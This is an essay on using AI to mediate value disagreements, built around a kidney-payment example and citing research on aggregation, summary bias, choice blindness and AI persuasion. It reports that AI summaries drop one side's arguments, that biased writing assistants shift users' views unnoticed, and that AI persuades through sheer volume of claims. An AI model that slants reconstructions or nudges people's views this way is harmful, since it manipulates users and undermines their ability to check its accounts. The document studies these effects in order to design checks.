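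People may not want that much caution. In *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence* (Awad, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2016), participants generally preferred following the most common label to leaving disputed arguments undecided, though not under every condition. The study's main example, about a witness who may have misidentified a suspect, has the same structure as the three-argument kidney map, where the two principles give different results but the majority's labels stay coherent. A preference for majority labels in such a case is weak evidence of what people would want when those labels contradict each other.

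Groups can also disagree about how to combine value rankings. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi, 2019) compares two methods. A group can merge its members' rankings and use the result to decide which attacks succeed, or its members can vote directly on which attacks succeed.

The two methods can give opposite answers on the three-argument kidney map. Suppose three opponents of payment rank protection first, then life, then autonomy, and two supporters rank life first, then autonomy, then protection. If the group votes on the attacks, three of the five think the charge of exploitation defeats the case for payment, so the group rejects payment. The group could instead merge the rankings with the Borda rule, which here gives a value two points for each first place and one for each second place. Life then gets 7 points, protection 6 and autonomy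 2. Because life outranks protection, the charge of exploitation no longer defeats the case for payment, and the group supports payment.

The merged result also depends on how the opponents rank life against autonomy, which the map can't show. If all three ranked autonomy above life, protection would get 6 points, autonomy 5 and life 4, and payment would lose. Each opponent would still accept the same arguments, because anyone who puts protection first accepts the charge of exploitation and rejects the other two arguments. An AI system that inferred the rankings from people's arguments would have to guess the order of life and autonomy, and its guess would decide the outcome.

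Lisowski and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, no method of merging rankings can always avoid this dependence. Voting on attacks instead can produce a set of attacks that doesn't fit any single ranking of the values.

### How far selection can move a recommendation

Voting advice websites show how much the choice of statements can matter in practice. Users say whether they agree with each policy statement on a list, and the site shows them which party's positions are closest to theirs. Before Belgium's 2007 election, political scientists building one of these sites for Flanders drafted 50 statements, of which they would use 36. They surveyed 1,000 people on all 50.

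Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans (2009), in *Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection*, used the survey to simulate what the site would have recommended with other selections. There are about 937 billion ways to choose 36 statements from 50, so they tried a random 500,000. For each one, they worked out the share of respondents whom the site would have matched with each party. These are the results for three of the five main parties or alliances:

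| | Average share | Standard deviation | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian Democrats and allies | 16.0% | 4.1 points | 5% to 32% |
| Vlaams Belang (far right) | 12.5% | 3.6 points | 4% to 26% |
| Liberals and allies | 6.8% | 3.9 points | 0.3% to 23% |

The respondents' answers and the parties' positions were the same for every selection. The extremes were rare, and about two-thirds of the selections gave the Christian Democrats between 12 and 20 percent. But even that range could matter to a party if hundreds of thousands of people use the site. Giving more weight to the issues each party emphasised in its manifesto increased the average standard deviation from 4.3 to 5.5 points.

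The simulation probably understates how much two independent designers could differ, because any two of its selections shared at least 22 statements. Walgrave and colleagues cite a 2006 Dutch comparison in which only 43 percent of people who used two sites got the same advice from both. They also counted only each person's closest match, which exaggerates the effect when two parties are nearly tied.

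Random selection can't correct any slant in the original 50 statements. The Socialists and their allies were the closest match for 39 percent of respondents on average, but won only 16 percent of the vote in 2007. This gap doesn't prove bias, since people vote for reasons other than policy. *A perfect match* (2014) compared the Belgian site's output with a separate standard, the party nearest to each voter on a left–right scale, and found them similar. A mediator in the kidney dispute would have no such standard.

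The simulation shows that experts can vet every statement on a list and still produce very different results depending on which ones they keep. It doesn't show how often the discursive dilemma occurs, because these sites add up points of agreement and don't derive a conclusion from premises.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to vote only on whether to allow payment. The way the premises are divided then can't affect the result, but the group may be unable to give a consistent reason for its decision. It may also make poor use of what its members know. *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation* (de Clippel and Eliaz) shows that when people want the same thing and each has imperfect evidence about the premises, voting on the premises makes better use of that evidence. This is a good argument for pooling views on whether payment saves lives, but a weaker one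 for pooling views on exploitation, because there Ruth and Daniel differ over values as well as evidence.

Voting on conclusions only postpones the problem if the group has to make several related decisions. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier conclusions are now premises for that decision. A majority could still easily reject the spending cuts.

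Another remedy is to let participants propose the premises. Daniel could then add a consideration the system had missed, and Maya could object to a question that made her seem to have no crux. But participants can also use the list strategically. Ruth could split the case against payment into many small objections, each with only a few supporters, and Daniel could propose the question about whether the two concerns coincide. Collecting the premises before anyone knows how the others will vote would help. Letting each side approve the wording isn't enough, since the Belgian parties had accepted the 50 statements in the simulation.

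A system can also test whether the result stays the same when the question is divided differently. It always does if more than half the group shares one complete set of views, because every statement in that set has a majority. Otherwise, the result may change. A question with two separate premises can be divided in three equivalent ways, ignoring the order of the premises and whether they are worded positively or negatively. For Ruth, Daniel and Maya, one of these divisions leads to payment and the other two lead to a ban.

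The number of divisions grows quickly, to 840 for three premises and about 54 billion for four. Most would be questions no mediator would ask, so someone has to choose which divisions are reasonable enough to test, and that choice can be slanted too. The test also can't produce a decision when different divisions give different outcomes. The system can still report each combination of views instead of announcing that "the group accepts both premises." It can report that Ruth supports payment, Daniel opposes it because he thinks it exploits the sellers, and Maya opposes it because she thinks it won't save lives.

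## Would people notice a mistaken or slanted reconstruction?

Reporting each person's own combination of views avoids the problems of voting on premises, but only if the system describes those views correctly. If it gets Daniel's reasons wrong, he might not object even after reading the reconstruction. In experiments, people have accepted, and even defended, the opposite of an answer they gave minutes earlier.

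### How a summary can lose one side's arguments

Cunningham and colleagues wanted to check AI summaries of European Parliament debates, so they tested whether AI could label the arguments made there. They had two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku, summarise two debates. They then mapped the arguments in each debate and each summary, and compared how much support the proposals had in each map.

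The comparison requires a number for each proposal, so the labels accepted, rejected and undecided are too coarse. Cunningham and colleagues used a rule called DF-QuAD, which gives every argument a strength between 0 and 1.

1. Each argument starts with a base score. In this study, proposals started at 0.5 and speakers' arguments at 0.2.
2. The rule combines the strengths of an argument's supporters into one number. Two supporters with strengths a and b count for a + b − ab, a third combines with that result in the same way, and so on. Attackers combine by the same formula.
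3. Let d be the gap between the combined support and the combined attack. If the support is greater, the argument's strength is base + (1 − base) × d. If the attack is greater, its strength is base − base × d.

Suppose there are two arguments for paying kidney donors (it would save lives, and adults may choose for themselves) and two against (it exploits the poor, and it would drive out unpaid donors). Each argument has a strength of 0.2, so each side's combined strength is 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.04 = 0.36. The sides are equal, so the proposal's strength stays at 0.5. If a summary leaves out the point about unpaid donors, the opposing side falls to 0.2. The gap between the sides is then 0.16, and the proposal rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.58. If the summary leaves out both objections, the proposal rises to 0.68, even though every sentence in the summary may be true.

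Cunningham and colleagues checked whether each proposal stayed on the same side of 0.5, and whether its strength stayed within 0.1 of the original:

| | Same side of 0.5 | Within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| First debate, Sonnet | 26% | 52% |
| First debate, Haiku | 19% | 30% |
| Second debate, Sonnet | 53% | 40% |
| Second debate, Haiku | 47% | 0% |

The first column makes the summaries look worse than they were, because a proposal that began at exactly 0.5 failed the test if it moved at all. In Sonnet's summary of the first debate, at least a quarter of the proposals failed despite moving by no more than 0.1.

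Other changes were much larger. In the second debate, a proposal to continue the EU's Better Regulation programme had a strength of 0.47 in the debate itself, meaning the objections slightly outweighed the support. Its strength rose to 0.54 in Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in Haiku's. On the researchers' maps, Sonnet's summary had five points for the proposal and six against, while Haiku's had three for and one against. All seven proposals that the researchers list as examples from this debate came out stronger in both summaries. All four summaries scored almost the same (0.82 to 0.84) on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, so that measure would not have revealed the difference.

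The study is small, and its measure depends on the accuracy of the maps drawn by Haiku 4.5, which had matched the human labels on only 68 percent of the test pairs. Some of its links look doubtful. For example, it counted the claim that isolation is not an option for Europe as one of the three points in favour of the regulation programme.

DF-QuAD also gives odd results when there are many arguments. With 30 supporting and 20 attacking arguments, both totals are close to 1, so the proposal's strength is only 0.505. A proportional summary, with six supporting and four attacking arguments, would raise it to 0.574. Shortening a debate can therefore push a proposal's strength away from 0.5 even if the summary is fair. But this effect only exaggerates the existing lead, so it can't explain why a proposal that was slightly behind ended up far ahead.

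### Whose views go missing

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025), also about the European Parliament, examined which speakers summaries leave out. It found that a speaker's chance of appearing depended on when they spoke, which language they used and which political group they belonged to. All the models under-represented speakers in the middle of a debate when they summarised the whole debate at once. To correct this, the researchers had the models summarise in stages, using a structure based on how parliaments debate. This did not help speakers of languages with less training data, whom the summaries represented less faithfully even when the models worked from the Parliament's official translations.

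People with unusual opinions face a similar problem. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), models summarised 1,000 opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI is changing people's lives. Every model represented the opinions of participants who thought they held a minority view less well than the rest. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* cites research by Zhu and colleagues that found the same tendency, and that the order of the contributions affected the summaries.

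A summary has to leave something out, so it may be fair to give less space to a view that few people hold, but doing so is a more serious fault in a search for cruxes. Suppose that, of 1,000 people, 50 oppose payment for organs because they think buying an organ wrongfully uses a person, and 400 oppose it because they think the price would be too low. If the summary merges the two groups under "exploitation", an organiser might offer a higher price without expecting the 50 to still object.

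### The same story from another point of view

A system's reading of a conflict can also change even when the facts stay the same. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), four models judged 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe an everyday conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models could blame the writer, the other person, both or neither. The researchers used another model to rewrite the posts, and also varied the instructions. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all preserved the original conflict.

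| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Small edits, such as a different place or time of day | 7.5% |
| A persuasive remark, such as "everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| A different point of view, such as "the main person" instead of "I" | 24.3% |
| The same instructions, moved out of the user's message | 22.5% |
| An explanation before the verdict instead of after it | 22.8% |

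The small edits made little difference, since the models contradicted themselves on about 8 percent of posts even when the researchers ran them three times unedited. The other changes matter more for a mediator. Daniel writes as "I", so a system that first restates his position as "Daniel believes" has changed the point of view before it looks for a crux. The researchers also adapted their instructions to each point of view, which may explain part of the 24.3 percent.

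In one post, a man said caffeine made his girlfriend anxious and asked whether he was wrong to question her decision to drink tea. Three of the four models blamed nobody. The researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three of the four then blamed him. On average, this kind of self-defence slightly increased the blame writers received.

These models were giving verdicts rather than finding cruxes, and all four are now old. But models designed to reason at length before answering also changed their verdicts, 19.4 percent of the time, when the researchers varied the instructions. If Ruth writes tentatively and Daniel writes defiantly, a system might give Ruth the more sympathetic premises because of their tone rather than their arguments about kidneys.

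### Defending an answer you never gave

Daniel could catch such mistakes if he reliably recognised his own views. Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden have used a technique from stage magic to test whether people do.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale from "completely disagree" to "completely agree". Half rated general principles, and the other half rated statements about current issues, such as whether the government should be forbidden to monitor email and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism. The researchers then asked everyone to read three of their answers aloud and explain them. By then, a slip of paper had come off the page, reversing the meaning of two of the three statements. Someone who had strongly agreed that such surveillance should be forbidden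 now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted.

Participants noticed 47 percent of the reversals, even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. Sixty-nine percent missed at least one of their two reversals. Independent raters, who read transcripts of participants' explanations without knowing their original answers, found that 53 percent had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their own view at least once.

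Indifference alone doesn't explain why people missed the reversals. The reversals they missed had moved their ratings by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, and nearly a third of the reversals of "completely agree" or "completely disagree" went unnoticed. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better than others at noticing the reversals.

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested whether altering people's answers changes what they think later. In two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants, people marked their agreement with 12 political statements on a tablet. The software moved two of their marks to the other side of the scale. An experimenter went over four of the answers with each participant, who could correct any answer by pressing a button. Half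 the participants only had to confirm each answer, and the other half also had to give reasons.

Participants corrected about half of the false answers in each experiment. They rated the same statements again a few minutes later and after a week. Compared with answers the software had not changed, the altered ones shifted towards the false answer by 12 or 13 points out of 100 after a few minutes, and by roughly 5 to 7 points after a week.

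The shift came almost entirely from false answers that people had accepted. A week later, 41 percent of ratings on those issues in the first experiment and 47 percent in the second were on the opposite side of the scale from the original answer, compared with 12 and 17 percent for unaltered answers. Some of that difference may have arisen because people were more likely to accept false answers on issues they felt less sure about.

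Giving reasons made the problem worse. Among people who accepted a false answer, those who also had to explain it initially moved about 10 points further than those who only confirmed it.

### Why approval is weak evidence

Suppose a system reports that Daniel opposes paying for organs because the sellers would get too little money, when he actually thinks that buying organs wrongfully uses people. The system asks him whether its account is right. He may approve it, explain why low prices are unfair, and come to care more about the price. If the system checked again a week later, he might approve the same premise more confidently, and the original error would be undetectable because the premise would have become partly true.

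Other experiments suggest that people may accept mild distortions especially easily. In *Depolarizing American voters*, Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020) covertly made people's ratings of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump more moderate during the 2016 presidential campaign. When asked for an explanation, 94 percent of participants accepted the altered responses as their own. A mediator that softened both Ruth's and Daniel's views might therefore get both to sign, while making them seem closer than they are.

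But people do not accept every altered answer. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, ran a similar test online before Argentina's 2015 presidential election, and 3,106 people finished it. Participants missed 55 percent of the altered answers, but strongly held views were much harder to alter. The researchers also told participants that their answers put them closer to the candidate they opposed. About 5 percent then changed their voting intention, not significantly more than the 3.9 percent in a group whose answers were not altered.

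Daniel may do better than these participants because he has written a statement in his own words, rather than just marking a scale, and he knows that an AI wrote the reconstruction. The participants had no reason to suspect that their questionnaire had changed. But confusing two kinds of exploitation is a much subtler mistake than the complete reversal of answers in the experiment. Nobody has measured how often people catch errors in AI reconstructions of their own moral arguments, so the figure of about half is only a rough guide.

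### When the AI favours one answer

In the choice-blindness experiments, only the participants themselves argued for the false position. An AI system can also suggest wording and reasons. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one answer. The assistant affected both the opinions in their posts and those they gave in a later survey.

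*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two later experiments, with 2,582 participants, on topics that included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. If someone typed "In my view", the assistant might suggest that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the US Constitution. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people with the biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale, including those who accepted none of its suggestions. About three-quarters of those with AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. A disclaimer like those on commercial chatbots did not prevent the shift.

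*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. The writers in that study accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could judge only the ideas the assistant presented. Similarly, Daniel might truthfully approve every premise in a reconstruction and not notice that his main reason is missing. The selection of premises can be slanted even when each one is fair, as it can when people vote on a list of premises.

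AI can also change minds when it argues openly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions. The persuaders discussed British policy issues by text with members of the public, who rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and stood to win cash prizes.

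The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had been practising against it.

Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the shift caused by AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

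Unlike a mediator, these systems had instructions to persuade. An accidental slant in a reconstruction would be less consistent than a deliberate campaign and would probably move people less. But the finding about the audience still applies. People's sense that the other side had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate (r = 0.05). Daniel should know more about his own reasons than about British policy, but he also has to judge the reconstruction of Ruth's argument, where he has no such advantage.

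The link between volume and persuasion suggests that if the system gives Ruth's case eight premises and Daniel's three, readers may find hers stronger just because it contains more claims, even if neither case contains an error. A mediator could limit this by giving both sides about equal space and showing the details only on request.

### Quotations and sign-off

A system can link each premise to the exact words it came from, which makes it easy to catch a premise with no basis in the text, such as a claim that Daniel thinks poor people cannot make decisions. The links help less when the system quotes real words but misreads them, as when Talk to the City attributed to Katja Grace an opinion she was only discussing. Quotations also can't confirm an unstated premise, and the premise a value disagreement depends on is often unstated. The system should mark such premises as its own additions,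 so that Daniel knows which lines to read most carefully.

Ordinary quotation links don't reveal omissions either, since they only cover what the reconstruction includes. Links from the original statement to the reconstruction would help. If the system displayed Daniel's statement and highlighted every sentence it had not used, he could see that it had dropped his remark about treating organs as goods. There is little direct evidence on how many errors either kind of link helps people find.

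Asking each side to approve the reconstruction is the only check that consults the person whose view it describes. A solver can confirm that a reconstruction is valid, but not that it matches Daniel's view. However, the choice-blindness results show that people can approve a reversed version of their own view. Suppose one reconstruction in five contains a reversed premise, and people catch half of these errors and never object to a correct reconstruction. Of every 100 reconstructions, they would approve 10 wrong ones and 80 right ones, so one in nine approved reconstructions would still be wrong. That is better than one in five, but a mediator would be wrong to treat approval as proof. For the same reason, the high ratings from participants in moral graph elicitation don't establish that the chatbot described their values correctly.

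A system could make Daniel's sign-off more informative by asking how sure he is of each premise and returning to those he approves with little confidence. Rieznik and colleagues found that people were less confident in altered answers than in unaltered ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. The system could also plant a premise it knows to be false. If Daniel approves that one, his approval of the others means little. The system would have to tell him about the planted premise straight away, without first asking him to justify it, because he might otherwise come to believe it.

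In both experiments by Strandberg and colleagues, people who had to explain their answers corrected about 10 percentage points more of the false ones than people who only confirmed theirs, though this difference could have been due to chance. But when people missed a false answer, explaining it shifted their views more than confirming it did.

Even if each person correctly approves the description of their own view, both can miss a slant in how the two views are presented together. Ruth and Daniel could both confirm that the system has described them accurately, even though it describes her reasons in detail and reduces his to a slogan. Both should see the whole map, including the sentence that names their crux.

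### Repeating the work and swapping the sides

A system can reconstruct the same statement several times, preferably with different models, and show where the versions differ. This catches random mistakes. If each version has a 20 percent chance of misreading Daniel and the errors are independent, three versions will all misread him less than 1 percent of the time.

Real errors are less independent than that. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, pairs of models agreed on an average of 71 percent of posts, but agreement can come from shared training data as well as from a correct reading. On ChangeMyView, models agreed with each other much more than with the people whose views they were judging. If every model takes "exploitation" to mean a low price, three versions will give Daniel the same wrong reason.

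Disagreement between versions is more informative than agreement. When a model gave varied verdicts on the same unedited post, an edit was about twice as likely to change the verdict as when the model was consistent. So if Daniel is worried about choice in one version and about risk in another, the system has found a good question to ask him. A majority vote would hide the difference and discard the minority reading even when it is right.

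Swapping the sides in the prompt tests for a different error, which is letting the order of the statements affect the result. The system reads Ruth's statement first and Daniel's second, then repeats the task in the opposite order to see whether the crux changes. With thousands of contributions, the system would need to shuffle them several times, because reversing the order once would leave speakers in the middle where they were. It could also rewrite both statements in the same plain, third-person style to check that it isn't responding to Ruth's modest tone or Daniel's angry one, though this needs care because rewriting may change the meaning.

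Neither kind of swap catches a bias that comes from the content. A model that tends to read neutral sentences about the death penalty as opposition will do so in any order. To find such a bias, a developer could test the system on matched arguments for opposite conclusions. To match Daniel's complaint, a supporter of payment might say that the present system exploits donors, because they take the risk while the surgeons and hospitals earn money. If the system gives a thoughtful account of one side's argument about exploitation and a caricature of the other's, it is not even-handed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite a related result from Cheng and colleagues, who found that models given opposing accounts of the same conflict affirmed both sides in nearly half of cases.

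### Measuring the map and letting people correct it

A developer can also compare the strength of each argument before and after summarising, as Cunningham and colleagues did. This catches one-sided omissions, which sign-off and quotations easily miss, and it works even when there is too much material for anyone to read. In the second European debate, half of the relevant arguments supported the average proposal, compared with 52 percent in Sonnet's summary and 65 percent in Haiku's. Even with this simple count, a developer would have noticed a possible slant in Haiku's summary.

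The comparison misses any error that leaves the numbers unchanged. If a summary replaces "buying organs uses people wrongfully" with "sellers would get too little money", and both attacks have a strength of 0.2, the proposal's strength stays the same even though the summary has lost Daniel's crux. The check can also raise false alarms when the map of the full debate is wrong. A developer should use it to decide which summaries a person needs to read, not to certify the ones that pass.

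Cunningham and colleagues suggest applying their measures to maps such as those in argumentative language models, which Freedman and colleagues proposed in 2025 for checking claims. In that design, a language model writes arguments for and against a claim and gives each one a base score. A rule like DF-QuAD then calculates the claim's strength. Anyone can follow how the answer depends on the map, so a user who disagrees can change a score or add an argument and see the result change.

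Suppose the system gives payment two supporting arguments and one attacking argument, exploitation, each with a strength of 0.2. Payment then scores 0.58, which makes Daniel look like he supports it. He objects that exploitation matters far more to him and raises its strength to 0.8. The attack now exceeds the combined support by 0.8 − 0.36 = 0.44, and payment falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.44 = 0.28. If he then deletes exploitation, payment rises to 0.68, so exploitation is his crux on this map. If Daniel says he would still oppose payment without the exploitation concern, the map must be missing one of his other reasons or giving it too little weight.

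Besides fixing errors, people can use a correctable map to test a proposed crux by checking whether the result matches what they would actually conclude. This check exposes wrong weights, wrong links and, if users think of them, missing arguments. But few people know clearly whether exploitation deserves a weight of 0.8 or 0.6, and they may leave the system's first number alone because it looks authoritative. If Ruth and Daniel edit the same map, the more persistent one could end up deciding the result, so each should have a separate copy, with a record of who changed what.

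Even when people can correct a map, the system chooses the arguments it starts with, which is how the writing assistants influenced people. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers who studied those assistants, told Science News that he asks AI for writing help only after writing down his own thoughts. Daniel could do the same by listing his reasons in order of importance before he opens the map. He could then compare the map with his list to see whether it left any of them out.
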